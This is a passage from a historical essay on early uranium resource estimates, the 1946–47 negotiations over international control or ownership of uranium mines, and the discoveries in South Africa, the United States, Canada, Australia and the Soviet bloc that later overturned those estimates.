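The 1949 test therefore refuted his estimate of Soviet industry more directly than his estimate of uranium. The Soviets do seem to have had difficulty getting ore. Their own promising deposits were remote and undeveloped, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that most of their early uranium came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 they had enough for industrial-scale enrichment. The shortage made the programme harder and more expensive for a few years, which is roughly the effect to expect from a shortage of *rich* ore when a government is willing to pay.

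### The argument that poor ore would be enough

The clearest statement of this view at the time came from Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale who edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) and wrote two of its chapters. A restricted draft circulated on 15 February, a month before the consultants finished their report. One surviving copy belonged to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff. One of Brodie's main propositions about the bomb was that the world's raw materials for making it "must be considered abundant" in relation to its destructive power.

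Like the experts who had advised the consultants, Brodie thought that rich uranium ore was uncommon. He counted only four places with substantial concentrated deposits, the same four that Smyth had named, and lesser deposits in Madagascar, India and Russian Turkestan. He thought it rather unlikely that prospectors would find wholly new deposits comparable to those of Canada or the Congo.

Brodie disagreed about how much those facts mattered. He argued that mining the ore and extracting the uranium made up so small a fraction of a bomb's cost that a country could afford to use much poorer deposits, within wide limits. Miners commonly worked gold ores with a fifth of an ounce of metal per ton, he pointed out, and vast quantities of granite held between a fifth of an ounce and an ounce of uranium per ton. He concluded that nations could have as much uranium as they really wanted.

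The Manhattan Project's accounts, which Brodie could not see, support the point about cost. By Chenoweth's figures, the project paid roughly $26 million for its uranium oxide, a little over one percent of its total spending of roughly $2 billion. The comparison with gold is weaker because it shows only that miners can work rock with very little metal in it when the metal sells for as much as gold. It does not show whether anyone could extract uranium from granite on a useful scale.

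Brodie also expected the bomb to set off intensive prospecting, which he thought might reveal much larger quantities of uranium in regions already known to contain it. He found it hardly conceivable that all of Soviet territory held no more workable deposits. In a general war, he argued, the ores of the Congo would go to whichever countries had the sea and air power to reach them, regardless of who owned them.

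Even if ore did not limit the number of bombs, Brodie and colleagues expected them to stay scarce enough for the next fifteen or twenty years that whoever used them would have to choose targets carefully. Production was slow and difficult, and its rate depended on the size of the plants. Brodie cited a press report that the physicist Niels Bohr had put American output at three kilograms of uranium-235 a day. An enrichment plant that recovered all the uranium-235 would need less than 160 tons of natural uranium a year to produce that much, a small part of world output even before the war. Real plants recovered much less, but the calculation helps to explain why Brodie worried more about factories than about mines.

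Brodie was also less confident than Groves that other countries would be slow to build a bomb. On 11 December 1945, eight days after sending the Trust's letter, Groves told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for our grandchildren. Brodie took him to mean that the Soviet Union and others would need many years to build one. Brodie had little doubt that the Soviet Union, France and probably several smaller European countries had enough scientific talent. He thought the hurdles would be engineering the plants to make bomb material and designing the bomb itself.

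A second challenge came from George Bain, an American geologist, whose 1946 paper put the world's uranium resources in the millions of tons. Secrecy kept the paper out of print until 1950, after the UN negotiations had collapsed.

Bain's figure is less startling when compared with the Geological Survey's numbers. Florida phosphate alone accounted for half a million tons, so only a handful of comparable deposits outside the United States would bring the world total into the millions. That total counts resources rather than reserves, and a mining company in 1946 could have used little of it at a profit. It is consistent with the view that rich ore forms only in special settings, but that view leaves out a large amount of lower-grade ore.

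Brodie and Bain thus raised the same difficulty in different ways. Brodie argued from the cost of a bomb that a government could afford to use poor ore, and Bain argued from geology that uranium was plentiful. These arguments are much more troublesome for the consultants' case together than separately. Neither defeats it alone, because poor ore could be affordable but scarce, or plentiful but too expensive to use.

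### What secrecy did to the estimates

Wu notes that the early nuclear scientists chose to keep uranium secret well before the Army took over with the Manhattan Project. By 1943 the secrecy was much stricter. The Union Mines geologists could not use the word "uranium" even in reports that the Army classified as secret. They wrote "SOM" for the metal, "SOQ" for its oxide and "S-37" for its minerals. The Army lieutenant in charge of buying Colorado uranium worked two blocks from the Union Mines office in Grand Junction and did not learn what it was doing until after the war.

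Secrecy made the estimates worse in at least one way. Union Mines was officially a private company looking for vanadium, so the Vanadium Corporation of America had no reason to open its mines to a rival, and the geologists could not explain that they were working for the Army. As a result, the national estimate left out the reserves of one of the Plateau's two largest vanadium producers.

Secrecy also kept the best evidence from critics. Brodie relied on government mineral yearbooks, the Smyth report, *The Economist* and newspaper stories, and concluded that Canada's uranium reserves were probably much greater than the Congo's. The Army had bought about six times as much oxide from the Congo as from Canada. Purchases are not the same as reserves, but anyone who had seen the figures would have been slower to reach that conclusion. The error did not undermine Brodie's main argument, because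 it depended on the cost of bombs, about which the public knew a little more. But he could not cite the Survey's phosphate figures, which would have helped him considerably.

People inside the government had the figures but few outsiders to challenge them. An academic geologist could have asked why the Trust's list of large low-grade deposits named only a few countries, or whether Argentina was on it because of its rocks or because someone happened to have written about them. But the consultants' public report contained only one sentence on geology, which gave geologists no basis for such questions.

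Secrecy perhaps had its largest effect on the number of known deposits. Groves wanted to keep the Trust's findings from Americans who might profit from them, but people who hope to profit are the ones who look for ore. During the war, uranium had no public price, and there was no public sign that anyone wanted much of it. When the Atomic Energy Commission later announced its need and offered set prices and bonuses, it started what Chenoweth calls a prospecting effort unsurpassed for any other metal. Few uranium deposits were known in early 1946 partly because the government had not yet told prospectors that it wanted uranium.

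The secrecy continued after the war. McKelvey and colleagues' summary of American reserves was still marked confidential in about 1951. The government released the Union Mines reports only in the late 1950s and early 1960s, after the uranium boom had peaked and too late for the maps to help prospectors. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act had also barred Union Carbide's own vanadium company from using the reports to acquire public land for uranium exploration.

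### Which figures the consultants saw

The consultants were better placed than Brodie to see the secret estimates, which were clearly within their reach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and days spent with geologists. Groves, who had signed the Trust's letter in December, was on the committee that reviewed their draft in March. It is unknown which of the estimates the consultants read.

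The 1946 plan contains a few hints that it drew on secret papers. It predicted that the American, British and Canadian advantage in raw materials would fade, which fits the fall from 97 to 35 percent in Groves's letter. Like Groves, it also predicted many new discoveries. It proposed that the Authority study how to recover uranium from poor sources, which would be a natural response to the phosphate figures. But a careful reader of the Smyth report could have reached all these views without any secret papers, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

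The letter might not have changed their minds. Even in its category for ore at any cost, it listed only four countries, which would have supported the idea that the areas to control were limited. The Geological Survey's work was harder to fit with the plan. The fertiliser industry held three and a half billion tons of Florida phosphate and had every right to mine it, so the deposit could not simply be closed off. If the consultants' geologists warned them about it, the sentence about special geological conditions does not mention it.

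Groves and the consultants seem to contradict each other because they meant different kinds of control. When Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible, he meant control that two governments could get by purchase and political pressure, against the wishes of the Soviet Union. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats absolute control of uranium as the condition for an adequate safeguard on raw materials. The consultants had in mind an Authority that would act with the consent of every country, including the Soviet Union, and could therefore enter places where the Trust could not buy. Groves's letter suggests that buying up uranium would give the United States and Britain only a temporary advantage, which was a reason to try for an agreement while they still had it.

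## The dispute over who should own the mines

It was awkward to ask governments to give up their mines, and the Americans gradually dropped the request during 1946. In March the consultants proposed that the Authority own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. In June Baruch asked for "dominion" over supplies, an ambiguous term. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission concluded, with American support, that international ownership of mines was not essential. The Soviet Union still would not agree, because it objected to much of the rest of the plan.

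### What each kind of control needs from geology

Six forms of control over ore came up in 1946 and 1947. They differ in when an international body takes charge of the ore and in what must be true of the deposits for each to work.

| Form of control | What the international body does | What has to be true about the ore |
|---|---|---|
| Owning deposits | Holds title to the ore before anyone mines it | Useful deposits are few, have clear limits and contain little else of value |
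| Leasing deposits | Pays for the sole right to mine, while the country keeps title | Much the same, though a lease can end when the ore runs out |
| Owning extracted ore | Takes title once a national or private mine has dug the ore out | Deposits can be numerous, but inspectors must be able to measure what each mine produces |
| "Dominion" | Has final authority over supplies, in a form that varies from place to place | Almost anything, provided surveyors know each deposit well enough to choose the form |
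| Production quotas | Limits how much each country mines | Inspectors can measure output and, if quotas follow reserves, geologists can estimate reserves |
| Inspecting national mines | Checks mines that others own and run | Mines are few enough, or conspicuous enough, for inspectors to cover |

Owning uranium in the ground would work for a single rich deposit like Shinkolobwe but poorly for Florida, where the uranium is in phosphate rock. An Authority that owned Florida's uranium would also own 3.5 billion tons of this rock, which the fertiliser industry wanted. Taking title only after the ore is mined would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to track how much ore leaves the ground.

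Quotas may require more accurate geological surveys than any other form of control. Two American surveys had just produced estimates of the uranium in the Colorado Plateau that differed by a factor of five, so a quota tied to reserves would have been very hard to set fairly.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission also distinguished several degrees of control over a working mine or plant. Inspectors would check the accounts, watch what went in and out, and look for secret activity. Supervisors would work alongside the managers daily and could order them to stop work for an inventory. Under international management, the managers themselves would answer to the control agency. A licence would permit an activity on conditions, which might include inspection or supervision. The commission pointed out that an agency could manage a plant without owning it. This made a compromise easier, because a country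 could keep legal title to a mine or plant that the agency ran.

### From ownership to "dominion"

Baruch's delegation began reviewing the plan in the spring. On 5 April Oppenheimer discussed it at Baruch's home, and one of Baruch's associates took notes. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer said the plan must not infringe sovereignty more than was acceptable. He thought this was easier because nobody outside the United States had a vested interest.

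That was roughly true of reactors and enrichment plants, but much less true of mines. Union Minière had owned Shinkolobwe's ore long before anyone wanted it for bombs, and governments were beginning to claim uranium for themselves. Groves had told the Combined Policy Committee in December 1945 about a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, according to minutes the State Department later published.

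John Hancock and Fred Searls, a mining engineer and associate of Baruch, objected to having the Authority own mines. The consultants replied in May. Their letter to Baruch is in the State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations*, along with several memoranda by Hancock.

There was a good practical case against ownership. Much of the world's uranium lay in rock that companies mined for something else, as the vanadium mills of Colorado had shown. If the Authority took over a vanadium mine, it would have to produce vanadium and compensate the owner for metal it didn't want. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had left open how to pay for deposits and how to choose which mines to work, and admitted that these questions were extremely difficult. A mining engineer could reasonably ask why the Authority should take on these problems if it would be enough to guard the mine gate and weigh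 what left.

The consultants' best argument for ownership was that guarding the mines and weighing the ore might not be enough. An inspector sees what the mine's owner chooses to show, whereas a manager who works for the Authority decides where the ore goes. Ownership could also end the competition for deposits, which would continue under inspection. Both advantages depend on there being few enough mines for the Authority to manage. If it had to run hundreds, it would need to recruit most of its managers from the national industries it was meant to control.

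International ownership had support abroad, though not yet from the British government. Hansard (1946) records that on 27 May the MP Raymond Blackburn asked whether Britain would back United Nations ownership or control of all significant uranium and thorium. He said almost all informed opinion in Britain and America favoured it. Herbert Morrison, answering for the Prime Minister, declined to make a statement until the UN commission had considered the matter.

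Baruch's speech of 14 June moved away from the consultants' wording without contradicting it. He said that one of the Authority's earliest purposes should be to obtain complete and accurate information on world supplies of uranium and thorium and "to bring them under its dominion". The precise pattern of control would depend on the geology, mining, refining and economics of each type of deposit. The Authority would survey the world continuously, and nobody could make equitable plans for production and distribution until everyone had the results. Baruch also listed ownership as one possible form of control, along with licences, inspection and management. Once control was in place, he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state relationships.

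Later that month three Americans discussed Baruch's speech on the radio: Thomas Finletter, a lawyer, Edward Shils, a sociologist, and Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on isotope separation for the bomb. In *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946), Urey explained that Baruch's technical proposals followed the consultants' report, and that the Authority would have the mines under its "direct ownership or immediate control". Finletter noted that the proposals left a good deal of room for interpretation.

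"Dominion" was a sensible choice while the geology was uncertain, because it allowed the Authority to own a rich uranium mine, license a vanadium mine and only monitor a phosphate pit. But a suspicious government could hardly tell what it would be agreeing to. It might accept inspection of its phosphate deposit and later find that the Authority had decided to take the deposit over.

### What the UN commission decided about mines

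On 31 July 1946 the commission's main negotiating committee asked its scientists whether effective control of atomic energy was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August and adopted their report unanimously on 26 September. They found no scientific reason to suppose that control was technologically infeasible, and they did not address the political questions. They attached special importance to raw materials because all the later operations require uranium. They thought safeguards at the mines would probably not be too difficult.

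The same scientists were hopeful about controlling mines even though they expected new searches and better methods for low-grade ore to increase potential supplies greatly. This is some evidence that informed people in 1946 could support control of raw materials without believing in a permanent shortage. However, the scientists did not say how many mines a control system could handle.

The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical and conditional, because the committee had only limited and incomplete information. He had a fair point, since neither Groves's letter nor the American surveys were public.

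From 15 October the negotiators met informally about twice a week to consider what safeguards each stage needed. The UN Atomic Energy Commission found that inspection would be adequate for mines and mills that a country had declared. Inspectors would need guards, unrestricted access to all equipment and operations, and their own means of weighing and analysing ore. Much of this resembled what mine managers already did to check for waste and theft. The managers' records gave a close check on the flow of material over a long period, though they could be inaccurate over a short one.

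The commission was much stricter about enrichment plants and the chemical plants that extract plutonium. Nobody could yet measure what went into and came out of these plants accurately enough to tell theft from normal processing losses. The commission wanted the agency to appoint the managers, and said this should remain so even if measurements improved, because the work was inherently so dangerous.

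Losing 1 percent of a thousand tons of uranium is more dangerous after enrichment than at a mine. Those 10 tons contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, which is within the published range for a single bomb. A thief who takes the uranium-235 after enrichment already has bomb material, while a thief at a mine has to remove about 18 tons of the best Shinkolobwe ore or about 5,900 tons of average Colorado ore, and then still needs an enrichment plant. The commission said that petty theft by miners would not matter.

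This is also why the commission wanted stringent safeguards at rich mines and was willing to relax them at poor ones. But companies often work poor deposits as open pits, which are harder to monitor because they can spread over a wide area and lack the single exit of a mine shaft. The commission thought that very low-grade ores containing other valuable elements would probably supply substantial amounts of uranium eventually. Checking a company's output against its known reserves would help in certain mines, but sampling in most mines was too inaccurate to establish how much ore was there.

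The first report, dated 31 December, proposed that control begin when ore leaves the ground. International ownership of mines and unmined ore was "not to be regarded as mandatory". The report did not forbid such ownership, and it recommended a strong agency with wide rights of entry. But after six months of study, the majority had dropped the requirement that the consultants had put first, mainly because inspection seemed good enough at that stage.

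### Could a country hide a new discovery?

One worry in the summer of 1946 was that a country could find uranium and not report it, despite its promises. Inspectors would have to visit places where geologists only suspected uranium, as well as known mines. It was also unclear which deposits were too poor to inspect, because the few people who knew how much uranium a bomb needed were keeping that amount secret.

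Ownership does not solve this problem, because an Authority cannot own a deposit it doesn't know about. It would have to search for hidden mines as hard as an inspectorate would. Ownership is also unnecessary for the consultants' "red light", since an unlicensed mine would be just as clear a violation under a licensing system.

The commission therefore relied on searching. It wanted governments to report geological formations that might contain uranium or thorium, and any mining operation large enough to be a source. The agency would have the right to inspect all mines in areas known or likely to contain significant amounts. In some cases it would also photograph these areas regularly from the air. Aerial surveys had already helped geologists locate uranium, and successive photographs would readily show a new mine.

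A photograph does not show what a mine produces, however, and the commission accepted that someone would have to visit. The system would probably work well against a new uranium mine in empty country, but less well against a government that quietly recovered uranium at an existing phosphate or vanadium works, where there might be no new mine to see. It also depended on geologists knowing which areas were "likely", and in 1946 their ideas about that were still changing.

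### The Soviet objection

Andrei Gromyko put the Soviet case against international ownership to the Security Council in March 1947. He argued that whoever controlled the agency could interfere in a country's economy, and that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority. This was a serious argument, because only Poland, of the other eleven members of the UN commission in 1946, was under Soviet influence. Control would also begin with raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet government saw this order, which Americans considered a safeguard, as a reason to refuse.

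In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that countries keep their own mines and plants and let an international commission inspect them periodically, with special investigations if it suspected a violation. For declared mines, the proposal was close to what the majority had already accepted, although the majority insisted on unrestricted access. The two sides disagreed more about enrichment plants and reactors, which the majority did not want any country to run for itself, and about the search for secret activity.

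In its second report, in September 1947, the UN commission proposed that the agency own ore from the moment it left the ground. National or private operators could mine it under licence, within production quotas. This arrangement dealt with the geological problem, because the agency could take the uranium and leave the vanadium or phosphate to the company. It did not satisfy governments that objected to foreigners owning their uranium. Quotas raised a similar political difficulty, because a country trying to catch up would want to mine faster than its rivals, and a hostile majority could use a quota to stop it.

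Even if all the world's useful ore had lain in five places, making it easier for the Authority to own, the Soviet Union would have had the same reasons to distrust the owner. Oppenheimer seems to have expected this distrust. In the April conversation that Hancock recorded, he called the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Russian one, and thought the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. Wu later criticised American policy for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

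Several countries with uranium had no seat on the UN commission that was discussing who should own it. In September 1946 the physicist Mark Oliphant, who had worked on the bomb, told a Liberal Party meeting in London that controlling raw materials was the most hopeful approach to the atomic problem. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Uranium Supplies* (1946), he added that Belgium had the largest supplies but no seat on the commission. South Africa and Sweden, which Groves had named as the holders of the large lower-grade deposits, had no seats either.

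Oliphant also said that the United States had "precious little" uranium, so it was not surprising that other nations grew suspicious when it advocated control. He was right about rich ore, but the Geological Survey's secret figures showed an enormous amount of poor ore in Florida. Publishing them might have eased the suspicion that the Americans wanted to control only what other countries owned. It would also have shown that controlling the world's uranium was a much bigger job than the consultants had suggested.

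## Where uranium was found after 1946

By 1960 companies and governments were mining uranium in South Africa, Australia, Canada, the American West and much of the Soviet bloc. Experts in the 1940s had foreseen some of this. A forecast for South Africa was very nearly right, and Bain's estimate of a world total in the millions of tons was about right. But Groves expected too much uranium from Sweden and Argentina, and other estimates for eastern Germany and New Mexico were far too low.

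Post-war statistics are usually in tonnes of uranium instead of pounds of oxide. A million pounds of oxide contains about 385 tonnes of uranium, so the oxide the Manhattan Project bought from its three main sources contained about 7,300 tonnes of uranium.

### Gold mines on the Rand

South African gold miners had been digging up unwanted uranium for decades. They worked the Witwatersrand, or Rand, the gold field around Johannesburg. Its ore is a conglomerate, a rock made of ancient river gravel, with grains of gold and uraninite between the pebbles. Uraninite is a heavy mineral that is mostly uranium oxide. R. A. Cooper reported it from the field in 1923, when there was little reason to follow up the finding.

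The Manhattan Project's need for uranium prompted a survey of the Witwatersrand in 1944, using a simple method described in *Discovery of Uranium in the Witwatersrand of South Africa* (Bourret, 1991). The field's 30 working mills were already separating heavy minerals from crushed rock, so the investigators collected these minerals and measured the uraninite in them. Because they knew how much rock went through each mill, they could calculate the uranium content of the original ore. They got provisional results with a Geiger counter in a Johannesburg hotel room while their samples went to the United States for chemical analysis.

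After seven months they forecast that the Rand could produce 6,000 to 8,000 short tons (12 to 16 million pounds) of oxide a year, about as much as the Manhattan Project bought from Shinkolobwe in total.

South Africa began production in 1952. Its output reached about 5,000 tonnes of uranium in 1959 and peaked again at about 6,000 in 1980, both within the forecast, which works out at 4,600 to 6,200. The investigators had a great advantage over colleagues searching libraries for old reports of uranium, because gold companies had been measuring the Rand's ore for half a century and their mills crushed a fresh sample of it every day. Bain was also right to treat the Rand as a major source.

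The British government knew about the Rand's uranium before the consultants began work. *Uranium politics of gatekeeping* (Asuelime, 2013) cites a British report of 31 August 1945 that put South African and Swedish reserves together at more than twice the known reserves of the Congo and more than ten times Canada's. The public learned of the South African uranium much later. *Uranium Found in S. Africa* (Press, 1948) reports that the governor-general told the South African parliament in January 1948 that the country had considerable quantities of uranium, and that the government would introduce a bill to control this "potentially dangerous commodity".

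Problems with extraction and price delayed production. At first nobody had a good way to extract uranium from such poor ore, but laboratories in the United States, Canada, Britain and South Africa had developed an effective process by mid-1947. In December 1945 Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, asked for an option on all the uranium South Africa could spare. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, declined because nobody yet knew what uranium was worth. Asuelime shows that British officials had assumed South Africa, as a loyal member of the Commonwealth, would simply hand over its uranium. In May 1946 Smuts told them that they could have South African uranium, but he still did not commit the country to selling any particular amount.

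Sweden, which Groves had paired with South Africa, has produced only about 200 tonnes of uranium in total. Its uranium is in black shale. In 1975 the U.S. Geological Survey described recovery there only at pilot-plant scale, from shale with 0.03 percent uranium oxide, which is unusually rich for that kind of rock. The Rand's ore is hardly richer in uranium, but its gold paid for the mining and crushing, and the Swedish shale contains nothing as valuable. Groves was right that both countries had large deposits but wrong that Sweden's could soon be developed commercially.

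### The American boom

The Atomic Energy Commission put American reserves for 1947 at 4.4 million pounds of uranium oxide, which contains about 1,700 tonnes of uranium. In 1948 it guaranteed minimum ore prices for ten years and offered $10,000 to anyone who found a rich new deposit. From 1951 it also paid bonuses on the first ore from new mines. The government was the only lawful buyer, so prospectors did not have to look for customers.

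The supply problem eased before prospectors had found much uranium. In December 1949 Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, said that adequate supplies, uncertain two years earlier, were now assured. According to the Otago Daily Times' *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949), Wilson credited new processes for low-grade Colorado ore, which had previously cost too much to treat. Nearly all Belgian and Canadian output still went to the United States, but Wilson said the country could keep making bombs from its own ore if a war cut off those imports.

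Wilson was speaking four months after the Soviet test and had a reason to sound confident. Known American reserves were still small. Around 1951 the U.S. Geological Survey put them at 2,800 tons of uranium in ore with more than 0.1 percent, or about 6.6 million pounds of oxide, only about 50 percent more than the commission's figure for 1947. But this was over a third of what the Manhattan Project had bought from all its main sources, and it was all inside the United States.

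The Survey's total left out several deposits, including Marysvale and White Canyon in Utah, the Sunshine mine in Idaho, and Grants in New Mexico, which proved the most important. In 1950 Paddy Martinez, a Navajo shepherd, picked up a yellow mineral from a limestone outcrop near Grants. A few years earlier Butler and colleagues had listed limestone as generally unfavourable for uranium. Prospectors who came for the limestone found much larger deposits in sandstone nearby, often hundreds of feet down.

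Union Mines had counted 9,240 pounds of oxide in New Mexico. The state has since produced about 340 million pounds, roughly 37,000 times as much. Most of this came from the Morrison formation, which Union Mines had mapped carefully further north, but from a different layer. Most of New Mexico's ore was hidden underground, in rock that the Union Mines geologists had not been asked to count.

A discovery in Utah exposed another gap in the survey. In July 1952 the geologist Charles Steen drilled into rich ore in the Chinle formation south-east of Moab. Government geologists had thought the area unpromising, and Union Mines had studied the Chinle in only one district. Steen's mine, Mi Vida, made him a millionaire and drew thousands of amateur prospectors to the Plateau.

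American production peaked in 1980 at nearly 44 million pounds of oxide, about ten times the reserve the commission had counted for 1947. Florida's phosphate contributed little. Fertiliser companies recovered uranium from it for some years, but only a few percent of the half million tons the Survey had estimated. Prospectors had found richer ore, so there was less need for the poor ore the government already knew about.

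### Canada and Australia

Canada's first great post-war field closely resembled the Rand. Near Blind River, Ontario, Geiger counters reacted strongly to a pebble conglomerate, yet surface samples contained hardly any uranium. Franc Joubin, a geologist, suspected that water had dissolved the uranium near the surface and left radioactive thorium behind. In 1953 his drillers found ore underneath. The town of Elliot Lake grew up around the mines. In 1975 the U.S. Geological Survey still ranked the field with the Rand and the Colorado Plateau as one of the largest uranium deposits known.

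With this field and others in northern Saskatchewan, Canada produced about 12,000 tonnes of uranium in 1959, well over one and a half times the Manhattan Project's total from its three main sources. Geologists of the 1940s could reasonably have expected to find more ore like the Rand's, since they knew what such rock looked like. But few had thought of it as uranium ore until the 1944 survey, whose results were secret.

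The next Canadian discoveries were harder to foresee. From 1968 prospectors found a series of very rich deposits around the edges of the Athabasca Basin in Saskatchewan, and later beneath it. The ore lies near the boundary between flat layers of sandstone and the much older rock below. Geologists in 1946 did not know that uranium occurred in this setting. At McArthur River and Cigar Lake, both hundreds of metres down, the best ore contains more than 10 percent uranium oxide, over 50 times the average grade that Union Mines gave for the Colorado Plateau. McArthur River alone has produced several times as much uranium as Shinkolobwe ever did. Brodie had thought it rather unlikely that anyone would find wholly new deposits comparable to those of Canada or the Congo.

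These mines suggest that the geologists who advised the consultants were partly right. Ore this rich does seem to form only under very special conditions, and very few places have it. But the geologists' list of those conditions was incomplete, so inspectors who relied on it in 1946 might have decided they could safely ignore the Athabasca Basin.

Most uranium has come from poorer ore. Three of the four sources Smyth named (Shinkolobwe, Great Bear Lake and Joachimsthal) are vein deposits, in which hot fluids left minerals in cracks in the rock. In 1975 the U.S. Geological Survey attributed only about 20 percent of world production to veins and a few related types. Western statistics at the time usually left out the Soviet bloc, where veins were important, so the true share may have been higher. Still, veins, the best-known kind of uranium deposit in 1946, were clearly not going to supply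 most of the world's uranium.

Australia was not on Groves's list of large lower-grade deposits. Miners had worked a few small radium deposits there, and the government offered rewards for uranium after the war. In 1949 Jack White, a farmer and part-time prospector, recognised uranium minerals at Rum Jungle, in the Northern Territory, from coloured pictures in a government pamphlet. A mine there supplied uranium to the Trust's successor, the Combined Development Agency, from the mid-1950s.

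In 1975, a mining company drilling for copper in South Australia found Olympic Dam, now the world's largest known uranium deposit. Its ore contains only about 0.05 percent uranium, and the mine's main product is copper. Australia has produced more than 200,000 tonnes of uranium.

The Rössing mine in Namibia has extracted uranium from granite since 1976. This partly supports Brodie's suggestion that nations could turn to granite if they wanted uranium badly enough. But Rössing's ore is roughly ten times as rich as the best granite Brodie had in mind, so ordinary granite remains untried.

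### How the Soviet Union got its uranium

The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, six days before the UN commission sent its first report to the Security Council. It held about 50 tons of uranium, much of it German. In 1945 a Soviet search team had found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt-Glewe, Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, later said the find had saved about a year.

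Germany had taken most of its wartime uranium from Union Minière's stocks in occupied Belgium. The first Soviet reactor therefore probably ran partly on ore from Shinkolobwe, the mine whose output the Trust was trying to keep from the Soviet Union. A hundred tons of oxide contains about 85 tons of uranium, so before it had a large uranium mine of its own, the Soviet Union had nearly reached the 100 tons that Groves considered the minimum stock for an atomic project.

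The plutonium for the 1949 Soviet bomb came from a second, bigger reactor in the Urals, which started up in June 1948 with about 150 tons of uranium. Together the two reactors needed roughly 200 tons, more than twice the Neustadt-Glewe stock, so the project had to mine the rest.

Some of that ore came from Soviet Central Asia. In 1945 the government set up a combine at Leninabad, in Tajikistan, to work deposits across the region, and it built the country's first plant for making uranium concentrate. The ore was poor and the mines were remote, much as Groves had supposed. The combine dealt with this by processing up to a million tons of rock a year by 1953. If the rock contained only 0.05 percent uranium, a million tons would have held 500 tons of the metal, five times Groves's minimum.

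The mines of East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more of the early uranium, with smaller amounts from Bulgaria and Poland. Joachimsthal, on the Czech side of the Erzgebirge, was the best-known uranium mine in Europe. The Soviet Union obtained the right to the mine's output in a secret agreement with the Czechoslovak government in November 1945, while the Trust was buying up the Congo's ore.

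On the German side, Soviet forces took over the old mining towns. In 1947 they put the mining under a company called Wismut, the German word for bismuth. The name was a cover story, as was Union Mines' interest in tungsten. Wismut conscripted many of its first miners and employed more than 100,000 people by the early 1950s. Many of them later died of lung disease from the dust and radon underground.

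Bain had estimated that the Erzgebirge held about 1,000 tons of recoverable uranium oxide, or roughly 850 tons of uranium. By 1990 Wismut had extracted 230,400 tonnes, and East Germany ranked fourth among the world's uranium producers. About half of Wismut's uranium came from around Ronneburg, in Thuringia, outside the Erzgebirge, and some came from other fields, but even a third of the total would be about 90 times Bain's estimate.

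His figure probably looked reasonable in 1946. At Joachimsthal's pre-war rate of output, 1,000 tons would have lasted 50 years or more. The Erzgebirge had also been mined for silver since the Middle Ages, so it was natural to think that most of what was there had been found. But earlier miners had worked the veins mainly at shallow depths and for other metals. Wismut eventually mined the veins to a depth of more than a mile. Its early managers had orders to produce uranium quickly and cared little about cost, a condition that Groves had mentioned and then set aside.

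This mistake did the most damage to hopes that a shortage of ore would hold back the Soviet programme. The Erzgebirge was the oldest uranium district in the world, and Klaproth had discovered the element in 1789 in a sample from one of its mines.

### The 1940s figures beside later output

The table converts four American figures from the 1940s into tonnes of uranium.

| Place | Figure from the 1940s | In tonnes of uranium | Later output in tonnes of uranium |
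|---|---|---:|---|
| Erzgebirge | Bain: about 1,000 tons of recoverable oxide | About 850 | 230,400 from Wismut, including other districts |
| United States | Atomic Energy Commission: 4.4 million pounds of oxide in reserves | 1,700 | About 375,000 |
| New Mexico | Union Mines: 9,240 pounds of oxide in reserves | 3.6 | About 130,000 |
| The Rand | 1944 survey: 6,000 to 8,000 tons of oxide a year | 4,600 to 6,200 a year | About 5,000 in 1959 and 6,000 in 1980 |

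The American comparisons are a little unfair, because a country that keeps exploring normally produces more than its first count of reserves. Union Mines never predicted that New Mexico would yield only 9,240 pounds. Bain's figure for the Erzgebirge was closer to a forecast, so it is the more serious error.

Estimates could also be much too high. Groves placed 65 percent of the large low-grade deposits usable in the longer term in the Soviet Union and Argentina. Argentina has produced less than 3,000 tonnes of uranium in total and stopped in the 1990s. It may have more in the ground, but nobody has found a deposit there that would justify grouping it with the Soviet Union.

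Bain was much more accurate about the world as a whole than about the Erzgebirge. Miners have extracted about three million tonnes of uranium since 1945, and several million more remain in known deposits. A geologist who reasons from the chemistry of the crust can get the total roughly right without knowing where the ore is. The Authority could have known early on that there was plenty of uranium to control, but its first job would have been to find the deposits, and the experts knew much less about where to look.

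### Uranium and thorium today

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency publish the standard count of the world's uranium, known as the Red Book, which they compile mostly from government figures. The latest edition lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified resources as of 1 January 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). The total covers uranium that miners could recover for less than $260 a kilogram, or about $100 a pound of oxide. It includes some ore inferred from limited evidence but excludes undiscovered deposits.

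Mines produced 61,924 tonnes of uranium in 2024. The world's 418 commercial reactors needed about 64,500 tonnes a year at the start of 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*), and stockpiles and recycled material can cover a gap of that size. At this rate of use, the identified resources would last about 125 years. The Red Book projects that demand will rise by 42 percent by 2050 in its low case and more than double in its high case. It concludes that there is enough uranium for either case, provided that companies invest in new mines in time.

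The total keeps growing despite mining. The previous edition gave 7,934,500 tonnes for 1 January 2023, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist*. Mines produced more than 116,000 tonnes in the next two years, yet the total rose by about 2 percent. New discoveries, better surveys and changes in estimated costs therefore added more than twice as much uranium as the mines produced. Companies and governments spent $1.8 billion on exploration and mine development in those two years.

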